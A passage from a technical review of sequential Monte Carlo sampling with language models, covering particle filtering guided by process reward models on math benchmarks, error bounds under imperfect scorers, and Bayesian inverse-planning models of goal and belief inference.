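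GPT-4o scored 76.2% on MATH500 and solved 4 AIME problems. The 1.5-billion-parameter math model passed GPT-4o's MATH500 score with only four particles. The "o1 level" in the abstract refers to o1-preview, which scored 87.0% on MATH500. The 7-billion-parameter model solved three or four more of the 500 problems than o1-preview, but it solved only 10 AIME problems, while o1-preview solved 12.

The abstract's other main result is a scaling rate 4 to 16 times better than search, measured by comparing the budgets needed for equal accuracy. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, DVTS needed 32 solutions to match particle filtering with 8, and with an 8-billion-parameter one it needed 128. Accuracy rises slowly with budget, so a lead of a few percentage points can correspond to a large difference in budget. The budget also excludes the computation used by the scorer, which has over four times as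 many parameters as the smallest generators and scores every step of every particle. Beam search and DVTS need this extra computation too, but GPT-4o answered without a separate scorer.

These comparisons date from early 2025 and use models from 2024. Frontier models now solve nearly all problems of this kind, and small models have also improved. Giannone and colleagues report that Qwen3-1.7B, a model trained to reason at length, solved 35.5% of the 2025 AIME without search. The older Qwen2.5-7B with particle filtering averaged 19.8%. Puri and colleagues' experiments are still useful for comparing methods that share a generator and a scorer.

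Even there, absolute scores depend heavily on the setup. Qwen2.5 1.5B with particle filtering scores 79.3% on MATH500 in the first paper and 60.2% in the follow-up, which used a random sample of 128 problems and a deliberately restrictive answer checker.

### Does sampling resist a flawed scorer?

Puri and colleagues argue that search relies too heavily on the scorer. Beam search cannot return to a low-scoring solution it has dropped, while a sampler only makes low-scoring solutions less likely to survive. Xu reports a case in which the first step of a wrong solution scored 0.9453 and the first step of a correct one scored 0.5156.

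Random resampling often keeps a correct solution that has received one bad score, but a particle that gets no copies is lost permanently, as a pruned beam is. If one of eight particles starts with the correct step and the other seven with the wrong one, beam search that keeps the best four always loses the correct solution. With eight independent draws, the correct solution survives 45% of the time if the weights are the scores and 51% with the softmax. Systematic resampling raises these figures to 58% and 68%.

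The protection is much weaker if the scorer repeats the same mistake. After five steps with the same pair of scores, the correct solution's share of the target falls from one in eight to 0.7%, or 1.6% with the softmax. Adding particles doesn't help, because the low share is part of the target itself. The last stage of the algorithm also loses some of the protection, because choosing the finished solution with the highest grade is best-of-n with the same flawed scorer.

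Particle filtering beat beam search on MATH500 for all three models in the table, by 0.8 to 3.1 points. Each score has a standard error of about 1.5 to 2 points, so the lead across all three models is more persuasive than any single gap. The AIME differences of one to three problems could easily be chance.

The follow-up paper's results are more mixed. On four sets of 128 problems and two models, plain particle filtering beat beam search in four comparisons, lost in three and tied in one, and no gap was larger than five problems. On the AIME, averaged over budgets from 2 to 32, it was ahead in every comparison except Qwen2.5 1.5B on the 2025 exam, where beam search led by 7.4% to 4.5%. Particle filtering looks somewhat better overall, but its advantage is too inconsistent to show that it is inherently robust to a flawed scorer.

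Puri and colleagues also state as a theorem that the weighted share of correct particles is an unbiased estimate of accuracy under the target. With a fixed number of particles, however, only the estimate of Z is unbiased.

### Good particles lost early

Giannone and colleagues studied the sampler's main failure, which they call premature exploitation. The first steps of a solution are weak evidence of whether it will succeed, so their scores should be moderate and similar. To check the scores, the researchers estimated how often 1,000-token partial solutions to 128 MATH500 problems would end in a correct answer. The scorer consistently overestimated the chance of success. When its early scores also differ sharply between particles, resampling fills the population with copies of a few openings, and correct openings with low scores are lost.

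Early scores do harm when later steps don't confirm the differences between them. Overestimating every particle's likelihood by the same factor, such as doubling it, would do no harm because the weights would keep the same proportions.

Their remedy, entropic annealing, flattens the resampling probabilities when diversity is low. It sets a temperature of

(N/ESS) × (1 − t/T),

where t is the current step and T the last one, and divides every score by it before the softmax. Suppose that eight particles have an effective sample size of 2 a tenth of the way through. The temperature is 4 × 0.9 = 3.6, and odds of 20 to 1 between two particles shrink to 2.3 to 1. Halfway through, with the same effective sample size, they would shrink to 4.5 to 1. Taken to the last step, the formula would bring the temperature to zero and make resampling greedy. The experiments avoid this by annealing only in the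 first half of a solution, and only if the effective sample size is at most N/2, which keeps the temperature at 1 or above.

If scores lie between 0 and 1, the softmax would never trigger annealing at that threshold. Each weight is e^score, so no weight is more than about 2.7 times another, and the effective sample size can't fall below about 79% of N. The experiments must therefore have used scores on a wider scale or let weights build up over several steps. If the softmax received log-odds, for example, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 would give weights in a ratio of 81 to 1. The formulas in the two papers don't show whether the actual sampler favored high scores more or less strongly than Bayes' rule would.

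Annealing also changes the target distribution. An SMC algorithm can resample with flatter probabilities and keep the same target if it then gives the survivors compensating weights, but the annealing formula has no such correction, so early scores count for less. Because those scores predict so little, the new target may well be better than the old one.

In a second technique, look-ahead modulation, the sampler extends each particle by one more step before resampling. It scores that step, multiplies the particle's weight by the score, resamples, and discards the extra step. The score is a rough, one-sample substitute for a twist function. The table shows the percentage of AIME problems solved, averaged over budgets of 2 to 32 particles and five runs.

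| Model and exam | Particle filtering | With annealing | With annealing and look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, 2024 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 13.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 2024 | 20.4 | 25.0 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 2025 | 16.4 | 18.4 | 19.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 2025 | 18.6 | 20.8 | 23.0 |

In the paper's results, annealing helped more with large budgets than with small ones, although the paper states the opposite in its list of limitations. Across four models and two exams, the gain was always larger when the average gave more weight to large budgets. When the average gave more weight to small budgets, annealing did worse than plain particle filtering in four of the eight cases. Perhaps a handful of particles has too little diversity for annealing to preserve.

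Annealing helped more when solutions could be longer. When Qwen3-1.7B could write up to 12,000 tokens per solution, it solved 38.9% of the 2025 exam with annealing, 26.6% with plain particle filtering and 28.8% with best-of-n. Plain particle filtering tended to settle on short solutions, while annealing also kept some much longer ones. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, annealing had no advantage. Giannone and colleagues acknowledge that annealing can soften overconfident scores but can't correct a scorer that is consistently wrong.

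### Looking further ahead

*Sampling for Quality* (April 2026), by researchers at LinkedIn, goes beyond one extra step by generating continuations to estimate future scores. For mathematics, the sampler scores blocks of 512 tokens because shorter stretches of reasoning often give the scorer too little to judge. After resampling 16 particles, it finds low-scoring duplicates and proposes a new last block for each. It generates two continuations from the old version and two from the new one, and uses their scores in deciding whether to accept the change. The table gives the percentage correct on MATH500.

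| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepSeek-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.8 | 49.6 | 36.2 |
| SMC on a sharpened base model, no scorer | 71.6 | 74.2 | 45.6 |
| SMC with a step scorer | 71.0 | 75.6 | 51.6 |
| The same with look-ahead moves | 79.0 | 78.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO, a reinforcement learning method | 74.0 | 78.5 | 49.2 |

"Sharpened" here means that the base model's probabilities are raised to the fourth power, which favors texts that were already likely. Sharpening alone accounts for most of the improvement in the two Qwen models. Adding a step scorer without look-ahead changed their scores by −0.6 and +1.4 points, and the look-ahead moves then added 8.0 and 2.6. DeepSeek-Math gained more from the scorer itself. The abstract describes the full method as consistently better than GRPO, although GRPO scored slightly higher on Qwen2.5-Math.

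It is hard to attribute the gain from look-ahead to more accurate sampling, because the two stages have different targets. The SMC stage sharpens and rescales each next-token distribution, while the look-ahead moves sharpen the probability of the whole text. As with masking, rescaling at every token gives a different distribution from sharpening the whole text. The moves also apply only to duplicates with low scores, so the output is not guaranteed to converge to either target.

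The method is "training-free" in that it does not change the base model, but the scorers for mathematics and science are trained networks. For the HumanEval programming problems, the score comes mostly from running unit tests, so those results belong with the program checks of Loula and colleagues. On GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, look-ahead added 3.6 to 6.1 points over SMC with the same scorer. DeepSeek-Math still did slightly better with ordinary low-temperature sampling and no scorer, at 43.0% compared with 42.4%.

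### Where the step labels come from

Mathematics suits this method because step labels are easy to produce. With an answer key, a program can generate millions of continuations and count how many reach the correct answer, without anyone reading them. People who label steps by hand can usually agree on whether a line of algebra follows from the one before. Answers also let researchers check the scorer, as Giannone and colleagues did by comparing its scores with actual success rates.

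Puri and colleagues say that their method extends to domains without a ground-truth verifier. They tested it on 150 questions about companies' financial documents and 325 problems, mostly in chemistry, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and the same mathematical scorer. Particle filtering got 70.3% of the financial questions and 84.2% of the other problems right, compared with 68.7% and 80.9% for the best alternatives. The scorer helped with financial documents even though it was trained mainly on mathematics. But every question in both sets has a reference answer, so the experiment shows only that the scorer can transfer from one subject with checkable answers to others.

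Suppose a chain of reasoning about a colleague includes the step "She thanked him twice, so she was probably annoyed." A language model could finish the chain eight times, concluding five times that she was annoyed and three times that she was grateful, but there is no answer key for checking which endings are correct. Annotators could instead mark the step as plausible or implausible, and a network could learn to predict their marks. Its scores would estimate how those annotators read the scene, which may differ from what the colleague felt.

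## How errors in the weights affect the samples

Process reward models often misjudge unfinished solutions, and learned twists also make errors. Golowich and colleagues asked how many particles SMC needs for a given accuracy when the scores of partial texts are imperfect. Their answer depends on how much the target differs from the base model in a single step and how much the imperfect scores shift the distribution of partial texts.

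### Coverage and divergence

Their main result is about the simplest form of SMC, in which the base model proposes each step (a token or a block of tokens) and the sampler resamples after every step. At the end, the sampler returns one particle, drawn with probability proportional to its weight. As before, ψ*(h) is the expected final score of the unfinished text h, and ψ(h) is the scorer's estimate of it.

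The first condition is a limit on action-level coverage. There must be a number C_act such that

g(y | h) / p(y | h) ≤ C_act

for every unfinished text h and every next step y. The ratio equals ψ*(hy)/ψ*(h), so the condition limits how much one step can raise the expected score. In the one-star review example, adding "until it broke" raises it from 0.1 to 0.82, so C_act is 8.2.

A limit on the ratio of target to base probability at each step is much weaker than the same limit on whole texts. If the target doubles the base model's probability at each of 20 steps, C_act is only 2, but the finished text is about a million times as probable under the target as under the base model. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, use this contrast to explain why guidance at each step can take exponentially less computation than rejecting whole outputs.

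The second condition concerns the scorer. Let g_t be the true distribution of openings of length t under the target, proportional to p(h)ψ*(h), and let π_t be the distribution that the imperfect scores imply, proportional to p(h)ψ(h). Their chi-squared divergence is

D_t = Σ g_t(h)² / π_t(h) − 1.

The divergence is zero if the two distributions agree and large if π_t gives little probability to openings that are common in the target. Multiplying every score by the same constant doesn't change it. In the review example, the target splits evenly between the two openings, but the bad twists of 0.01 and 0.25 implied a split of about 14% to 86%, so the divergence is 0.25/0.138 + 0.25/0.862 − 1, or about 1.1.

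### The bound

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of texts. With H steps and N particles, Golowich and colleagues prove that the total variation distance between SMC's output and the target is at most

√(C_act/N) × (H + √D₁ + √D₂ + … + √D_{H−1}).

Suppose a text has 100 steps, C_act is 2 and every divergence is 1. The bracket is then 199, and the bound guarantees an error of at most 0.1 only with about 7.9 million particles. Halving the allowed error or doubling the text's length requires roughly four times as many particles.

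The proof starts from the estimate Ẑ. Let ν(x) be the share of the final weight that falls on text x in one run. Averaged over runs, Ẑ × ν(x) is exactly Z × g(x), whatever the intermediate scores. If Ẑ were the same in every run, the average of ν(x) would therefore be g(x), and the output would follow the target exactly. The error comes from the fluctuations of Ẑ, and it is at most

E|Ẑ − Z| / (2Z).

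For the earlier A/B example with ten masked draws, this formula gives 0.15, while the actual error is about 0.08.

The next part of the proof limits the fluctuations. Multiplying the current estimate Ẑ after each step by the particles' weighted average of ψ*/ψ gives a forecast of the final Ẑ that uses the true scores instead of the imperfect ones. This forecast starts at Z, ends at the final Ẑ, and has an expected change of zero at every step. It changes only because the sampler draws a finite number of particles, and the average size of its change at step t is at most Z × √(C_act(1 + D_{t−1})/N), where D₀ is zero. Adding up these changes gives the bound, because √(1 + D) is at most 1 + √D.

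The constants in the published bound are loose. Keeping the factor of one half and the original square roots from the proof would reduce the number of particles from 7.9 million to about one million, which is still far more than anyone uses for a language model.

Zhu and Lu had published a different guarantee a month earlier. It requires each score to be within a factor of 1 + ε of the average score one step later, for every possible text. With 100 steps, scores that at most double or halve from one step to the next, and a permitted error of 0.1, their formula requires about 12 million particles for ε = 0.01 and about 10²⁹ for ε = 0.1. The second number is so much larger because discrepancies of 10% per step can compound to a factor of almost 14,000 over 100 steps. Zhu and Lu also prove that some of this growth is unavoidable, since in the worst case the work of any sampler must grow at least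 as fast as (1 + ε) to the power 2H/3.

Golowich and colleagues' condition is easier to satisfy in one respect, because it averages the errors over texts instead of limiting the largest error. It also allows errors of constant size at every step, provided they do not build up.

### Why samplers can do better than the guarantee

Puri and colleagues' sampler improved math scores with as few as four particles, so the bound is a poor guide to how many particles a practical system needs. One reason is that C_act must cover every possible next step, including ones that almost never occur. Golowich and colleagues call C_act "essentially impossible to compute" in their own experiments, and prove a version of the bound that ignores rare violations.

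The divergences have the same weakness. Suppose an opening makes up 0.1% of the target, but the scores imply a probability a million times too small. This opening adds 1,000 to the divergence, although a sampler that never produced it would be off by only 0.001. A second version of the theorem replaces each divergence with a cutoff M and the probability that a text from the target is underrepresented by more than a factor of M. The rare opening then adds at most 0.001 to the error bound at each step where the scores underweight it.

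How fast the error falls as N grows is also uncertain. The bound is proportional to 1/√N, so ten times as many particles reduce it by a factor of about three. In the worst case that Golowich and colleagues constructed for perfect scores, the error is proportional to 1/N. They leave open which rate is right in general.

Total variation distance is a demanding standard because it requires the sampler to produce every phrasing of every solution with the right frequency, while someone with a math problem needs only one correct answer. In the experiments, the sampler made good use of the scores even though the divergences were far larger than the number of particles.

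### Perfect scores and missing lookahead

Plain SMC produces errors even if every score is perfect. Suppose the base model writes 0s and 1s with equal probability, and each 1 doubles the final score. The target then writes a 1 with probability 2/3 at every step. With ten particles, SMC writes a 1 about 65.1% of the time. After 10,000 steps, its output has about 150 too few 1s, which is about three times the standard deviation of the number of 1s.

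Rescaling the weights causes the bias. If many particles draw a 1 in the same round, each gets a smaller share of the total weight. The bias grows in proportion to H, while the natural variation in the number of 1s grows with √H. The number of particles must therefore grow at least in proportion to √H to keep the bias within that variation. A single particle that used the same perfect scores to choose its tokens would sample the target exactly.

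Golowich and colleagues repair this with rejection sampling. Their modified algorithm picks a particle at random, extends it with the base model, and accepts the result with a probability proportional to ψ(hy)/ψ(h). It repeats this until it has N accepted particles, then moves on to the next step. In the example, it accepts every 1 and half of the 0s, so exactly two-thirds of the accepted symbols are 1s on average, however many particles there are. The error of this algorithm is at most

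(√D₁ + … + √D_{H−1}) / √N,

which is zero for perfect scores. With 100 steps and divergences of 1, an error of 0.1 still requires about 980,000 particles. With divergences of 0.0001, about 100 are enough. The price is the rejected extensions, whose number depends on how much a single step can raise the score.

Another modification is to run SMC to the end, keep the output with probability proportional to Ẑ, and otherwise start again. This works because the average of Ẑ × ν(x) is exactly Z × g(x). In the A/B example, the estimated share of A averaged 0.39 across runs, but weighting each run by its Ẑ gives the correct 0.31. If the scores are within a constant factor of the truth for every text, the error of this method falls exponentially as the numbers of particles and restarts increase.

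None of these algorithms uses later scores to decide which particles to keep now. Golowich and colleagues prove that any method with this restriction needs more than log H/(4 log log H) particles for long texts, where H is the number of steps, even if every score is within a factor of about 20 of the truth. Their construction uses delayed scores. If the score doesn't show whether a choice was good until the next step, a single particle already contains that choice. Several particles can keep both options open, but the construction nests delays inside longer delays until there are too few particles to cover all the options. The formula gives only 1.3 particles for a text of a million steps, so the result has no practical effect, but it proves that no fixed number of particles is enough for all lengths.

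Rohatgi and colleagues deal with late scores by backtracking. Their algorithm keeps one text and sometimes deletes its last token, with a probability that depends on the scores. It needs on the order of H² sequential steps to approach the target, while SMC can extend all its particles in parallel and finish in H rounds. Golowich and colleagues show that the texts the backtracking algorithm visits have the same distribution as the particles of a certain variant of SMC.

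### Tests on stories and mathematics

Golowich and colleagues tested the theory on a task with known true scores, which they call prompt switching. The target is the output of a language model under one prompt, and the proposals come from the same model under another. The final score is the ratio of the text's probabilities under the two prompts. The correct score of an unfinished text is the same ratio for the text so far, so the model can compute it exactly.

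In the test of scorer accuracy, the two prompts were identical and asked for a short story, such as a scene in which a dragon negotiates peace with the last human kingdom. SMC therefore had nothing to correct, and any error came from misleading scores or from resampling itself. The researchers created 50 sets of scores, each initially favoring a different style, such as a news article, and becoming exact by the last of 64 tokens. They ran SMC with 32 particles on Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model.

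Scores that were further from the truth led to larger sampling errors, with a correlation of 0.81. The researchers measured this distance with the KL divergence because the chi-squared divergence was too noisy to estimate. In a second test, with perfect scores and different prompts, the error rose with the KL divergence between the base model and the target. Both conditions therefore predict sampling error, at least when KL divergence is substituted for chi-squared divergence. The researchers also measured sampling error indirectly, by comparing the average log-probabilities, under the two prompts, of the sampled tokens and of tokens from the target. Two quite different distributions could have the same averages.

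For mathematics, they compared SMC with best-of-n on each problem separately, whereas earlier studies had mostly reported averages. They gave each method 32 samples from a small Qwen2.5 model, used the same 7-billion-parameter scorer as Puri and colleagues, and ran each method 100 times per problem. SMC was at least as accurate as best-of-n on the vast majority of the Math500 problems and more accurate on most of the AIME problems. Its higher average therefore doesn't come from large gains on a few problems outweighing losses on many others.

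For ten Math500 problems, Golowich and colleagues made the scorer's outputs sharper or flatter and estimated the chi-squared divergence for each version. Contrary to the theory, versions with a larger divergence often led to higher accuracy. The researchers suspect that sharper scores remove more of the wrong partial solutions but also lose some kinds of correct ones.

For example, suppose half of the correct solutions to a problem use algebra and half use geometry. One scorer's distribution is 98% correct algebra, 1% correct geometry and 1% wrong solutions. Its divergence from the target is about 24, although 99% of its solutions are correct. Another scorer's distribution gives 30% to each correct method and 40% to wrong solutions. Its divergence is only 0.7, but just 60% of its solutions are correct.

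Another reason the theory may not fit this experiment is that the theorem requires the finished solution to get its true score, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. In the experiment, the same imperfect scorer also graded the finished solutions, so sharpening its scores changed the target distribution as well as the intermediate steps toward it. The experiment compared versions of a single scorer on only ten problems, so it doesn't show that better-trained scorers are useless.

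### When the final score is wrong

All of these guarantees assume that the score of the finished text is exact. Golowich and colleagues build this into their definition of a scorer, and so do Zhu and Lu. Kim and colleagues note that errors in learned twists leave the target unchanged because the final score is exact. Rohatgi and colleagues point out that convergence to the true target is impossible without the exact final score.

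Suppose the base model is equally likely to answer a question "yes" or "no", and commits to one of them early in the text. An exact final score would be 0.8 for "yes" and 0.2 for "no", so these are also their probabilities under the true target. A judge model instead scores "yes" 0.4 and "no" 0.6.

In the first case, the sampler uses the judge's scores only for the unfinished texts and uses the exact scores at the end. After the early resampling, about 40% of the particles have the answer "yes". The final weights are 0.8/0.4 = 2 for "yes" and 0.2/0.6 = 1/3 for "no". The weighted share of "yes" is (0.4 × 2)/(0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 1/3) = 0.8, which is correct.

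In the second case, the unfinished texts get the exact scores and the judge scores the finished ones. About 80% of the particles have the answer "yes" after the early resampling, but the final weights are 0.4/0.8 = 1/2 for these particles and 0.6/0.2 = 3 for the others. The share of "yes" therefore falls to (0.8 × 1/2)/(0.8 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 3) = 0.4. The table gives the probability that SMC returns "yes", averaged over the randomness in both rounds.

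| Particles | Judge scores unfinished texts, final score exact | Unfinished texts scored exactly, judge scores finished texts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| No limit | 0.80 | 0.40 |

Adding particles steadily reduces the effect of the judge's errors in the middle column but makes the result worse in the right-hand column. There, the result differs from the true probability by 0.3 with one particle, when the scores have no effect, and by 0.4 with a thousand, when the samples closely match the judge's target. The mean of log Ẑ would rise even as this error grew, because Ẑ estimates the normalizing constant of the judge's target.

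Best-of-n makes a larger error with the same judge, because it returns "no" whenever at least one of its samples is "no", which happens 99.9% of the time with ten samples. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that best-of-n with an imperfect reward model suffers from this kind of reward hacking when n is large. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes a similar risk for a method that keeps high-scoring answers in the model's context while it writes new ones. Answers that exploit a flaw in the scorer stay in the context and lead later answers toward the same flaw. SMC stops at 0.4 because its target still includes the base model's probabilities, which limits the error but doesn't remove it.

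## Inferring goals and beliefs with an explicit model of the agent

People act on their goals and beliefs, so their observed actions are evidence of what they want and believe. This is better evidence than a judge model's score, which is a guess about an answer that nobody has observed. Each particle can be a hypothesis about a person's mind, weighted by the probability it gives to what the person did. This requires a model of how minds produce actions, but no answer key. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) proposed that people understand each other in a similar way, using a rough model of how others plan to infer their goals from their actions.

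### How much one step reveals

Suppose a woman stands in a corridor with a coffee machine to her left and a printer to her right, and the two goals are equally likely. A step towards her goal costs her 1. A step away costs 3, because she has to walk back before she can make progress. Models of this kind usually assume that people prefer cheap actions without always choosing them:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(−β × cost).

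The parameter β sets how reliably she picks the better step for her goal. At β = 1, she steps left with probability e⁻¹/(e⁻¹ + e⁻³) = 0.88 if she wants coffee and 0.12 if she wants the printer. Seeing her take one step to the left therefore raises the probability that she wants coffee from 0.5 to 0.88, and a second step raises it to 0.98. At β = 0.25, she picks the better step only 62% of the time, and two steps to the left raise the probability that she wants coffee to just 0.73.

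How strongly the two steps support coffee depends on the assumed β. If her true β is 0.25 and the observer assumes 1, the observer will be 98% sure that her goal is coffee in cases where that is true only 73% of the time. This error is in the target distribution, so more particles won't reduce it. The list of goals matters as much as β. If she is walking to a fire exit beyond the coffee machine and the exit is not on the list, two steps left still raise the probability of coffee to 0.98.

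With two goals, an observer can compute all this exactly. Sampling becomes useful when a hypothesis also includes a plan or a history of beliefs, or when there are too many goals to check. As each new action arrives, SMC multiplies each particle's weight by the probability of that action under that particle's hypothesis. Sampling with process reward models involves no such incoming observations.

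### Adding what the person can see

The woman in the corridor knows where everything is. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) dropped that assumption in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, with a model they call Bayesian theory of mind. In their main example, a student looking for lunch can see a Korean food truck from the office but not a second parking spot behind a building. The student walks past the Korean truck, looks round the corner, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one.

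The student may have walked past the first truck for at least two reasons. The student may want Lebanese food and expect to find the Lebanese truck round the corner, or want Mexican food and expect to find the Mexican truck there. Turning back is strong evidence against the first explanation. Participants concluded that the student liked Mexican food best and had wrongly believed that the Mexican truck was there, although no Mexican truck appears in the scene.

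For a single action A, the probability of a full explanation is proportional to

P(A | B₁, D) × P(B₁ | P, B₀) × P(P | S) × P(B₀, D, S).

From right to left, the factors are the prior over the student's initial beliefs B₀, desires D and the situation S; the probability of what the student can see, P, given the situation; the probability that seeing it changes the beliefs from B₀ to B₁; and the probability of the action given the new beliefs and the desires. The model assumes that the student notices everything in the line of sight, updates beliefs by Bayes' rule, and plans sensibly, with the same exponential rule allowing for occasional poor choices. Baker and colleagues set β to 2.5 because that value best fitted the participants' judgments, not by measuring it from anyone's walking.

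In the first experiment, 16 people watched each of 73 animated scenarios and rated the agent's desires and initial beliefs. In the second, participants could not see the food carts and had to infer their locations from the agent's path. The table shows how closely the full model and three simpler ones correlate with the average human judgment.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Unseen locations |
|---|---|---|---|
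| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent knows the true situation | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Cues from movement, no mental states | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The last column is the best evidence for the full model. The movement cues did much worse than the full model there, even with 48 fitted weights, whereas they did about as well on beliefs in the first experiment. The 0.91 for desires is less impressive than it looks, because the 73 scenarios fall into seven types, and within a type the model's predictions were almost unrelated to the differences in people's ratings (a partial correlation of 0.07).

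These are correlations with human judgments. An animated triangle has no real food preferences, so there was nothing else to compare with. Human judgments are the right comparison for a theory of how people infer what others think and want, but the comparison can't show whether people infer it correctly.

### Agents whose plans fail

Computing the best route to every goal in advance is feasible on a small map but not in most other settings. It also makes failure hard to interpret, since an agent that plans perfectly does not walk into dead ends. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) address both problems in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* by assuming that the agent plans only a little way ahead.

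Their algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search, gives each particle a goal and a partial plan. It assumes the agent searches for a plan until a randomly drawn budget runs out, follows the partial plan it has found, and searches again when the plan ends or something unexpected happens. The algorithm extends a particle's plan only when the old one runs out, and weights the particle by how well its predicted states match the observed ones. When the effective sample size is low, the algorithm resamples and can then propose changes to the particles. One kind brings back goals close to the agent's current position, in case resampling dropped them too early. The other picks a moment near where the predicted path diverged from the observed one and replans from there.

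In one test scenario, an agent in a maze wants a blue gem behind locked doors. It uses its first key on the nearest door and gets stuck. A careful planner would have collected two other keys first, but to a planner with a small planning budget, opening that door looks like progress. The "blue gem" particles therefore keep their weight, and the algorithm infers the right goal even though the agent can no longer reach it.

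Putting the randomness into planning also changes how the observer interprets backtracking. In the corridor model, each step is a separate random choice, so a person who turns around may just have made a few bad choices in a row. In another maze scenario, an observer using that kind of model still favored the yellow gem as the goal after the agent had turned back for a second key, while Sequential Inverse Plan Search switched to blue, as people did. Over ten paths, its inferences had a correlation of 0.89 with those of human observers, compared with 0.51 for the rival method. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe the human study, which had only eight participants, as a pilot.

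They also checked the inferences against the agents' actual goals. The table shows how often the true goal ranked first after three-quarters of the path, for different kinds of agent.

| Agent | Maze (3 goals) | Spelling with blocks (5 goals) |
|---|---|---|
| Plans as the observer assumes | 73% | 87% |
| Judges distance to the goal better than assumed | 90% | – |
| Judges distance to the goal more crudely than assumed | – | 43% |
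| Five human players | 79% | 73% |

The results with human players are encouraging. The 43% gives some idea of how much a wrong model of the agent can hurt inference, although Zhi-Xuan and colleagues attribute part of such drops to behavior so random that it reveals little.

### Goals that are not on a list

Some of the same researchers later studied goal inference with many more possibilities than three gems or five words. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) asked people to watch an agent stack lettered blocks and guess the word, which could be any English word of three to eight letters. Depending on the blocks, there were 145 to 807 possible words.

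Their sampler gets its hypotheses from a language model in the old, modest sense, a table of which letters tend to follow which. (They mention large language models only as future work.) When the agent puts "i" on "nk", the letter model may propose "pink". A planner then works out how an agent spelling "pink" would have moved, and the particle's weight is

P(goal, plans and observed actions) / Q(goal),

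where Q is the probability of proposing that word. The division keeps a word from gaining credit just because it comes to mind easily. If the agent next puts "t" on top of "p", the letter model alone would still favor "pink". But someone who needed the "p" would hardly bury it, so the particle loses most of its weight and resampling removes it.

One hundred people played, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues measured how much each method's guesses overlapped with the players' guesses, on a scale from 0 to 1. The sampler with two particles scored 0.35, exact inference over all the words scored 0.31, and the letter model alone scored 0.30 to 0.32. The overlap between one half of the participants and the other was 0.44. The differences between methods are small, and the researchers had tuned the settings to make the guesses resemble people's.

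The sampler matched people best with two particles, but with ten it gave the correct word a higher probability, 0.18 instead of 0.15. People can be slow to give up a misleading early guess, and a sampler with few particles has the same weakness. Choosing the number of particles that best matches people would therefore give a less accurate sampler.

### Letting a language model build the model

Researchers wrote the mazes, costs and planners above by hand. Two early systems that combined inverse planning with large language models, BIP-ALM and LIMP, still handled only goals and beliefs about where objects are in household-style settings, as *Who Knows What* (2026) points out. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model for nearly the whole process. The model reads a story, lists the events, selects the relevant mental variables (a goal, a belief, what the person saw),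 proposes a few values for each, and estimates the probabilities that connect them. Ordinary arithmetic then combines these probabilities into a posterior.

AutoToM starts with the simplest model that could answer the question and looks only at the last event. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, a coworker swaps it for almond milk while Noor is busy, and Noor makes the coffee. The first model gives each belief a probability of 0.5. AutoToM then tries adding variables or earlier events, guided by

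utility = −(entropy of the answer) − α × (number of mental variables),

where entropy measures uncertainty and α is the price of complexity. The revised model gives a probability of 0.9 to the correct answer, that Noor believes the pitcher holds oat milk.

This rule favors confident models. If the revised model had given 0.9 to almond milk, its entropy would have been the same. The utility does not depend on whether the new variables make Noor's actions easier to predict, so the search can stop at a model that is confident but wrong. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the search sometimes misses a relevant variable.

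AutoToM, using GPT-4o for reading and estimating, averaged 82.4% on five theory-of-mind benchmarks. GPT-4o alone averaged 63.4%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, the best reasoning model in the comparison, averaged 74.2%. About 70% of AutoToM's lead over Gemini comes from one benchmark, MMToM-QA, which is about people searching for objects at home. Gemini was about a percentage point ahead on the two benchmarks that involve reasoning about what one person thinks another is thinking. BIP-ALM and LIMP each beat GPT-4o on the benchmark they were designed for but averaged only 42% and 49% over all five, so their handwritten models transferred badly.

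Zhang and colleagues also wrote captions for animations from the 2009 and 2017 studies and compared AutoToM's probabilities with the original participants' judgments. The table gives the correlations.

| Judgment | AutoToM | GPT-4o | o3-mini-high | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals, everything visible | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Desires, partly hidden scene | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
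| Beliefs, partly hidden scene | 0.73 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.60 |

AutoToM did better than GPT-4o alone in all three rows, but it did better than the reasoning models only when the agent couldn't see everything. The language models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the gap may have narrowed.

AutoToM uses SMC only when it has to infer goals as events unfold. In a simulated household, a helper watched another agent set the table or wash dishes, updated weighted guesses about the agent's goal after each action, and helped with the task. AutoToM's guesses sped up the tasks by 27.7%, compared with 6.8% for GPT-4o's guesses and 6.3% for goals picked at random. There were only 20 episodes, but time saved is a useful measure because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of what the agent was thinking.

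### What a story leaves out

The block game has everything inverse planning needs: a complete description of the world, a fixed set of moves with known costs, a dictionary of possible goals, and a planner that can work out how someone would pursue each goal. A story about an office has almost none of this. A woman who thanks a colleague twice for some notes could have thanked him once, said nothing, or copied in the manager, but the costs of these options aren't specified. Some actions also carry no information. If she would thank him with probability 0.9 whether she was grateful or annoyed, the update multiplies every particle's weight by 0.9 and the posterior doesn't change.

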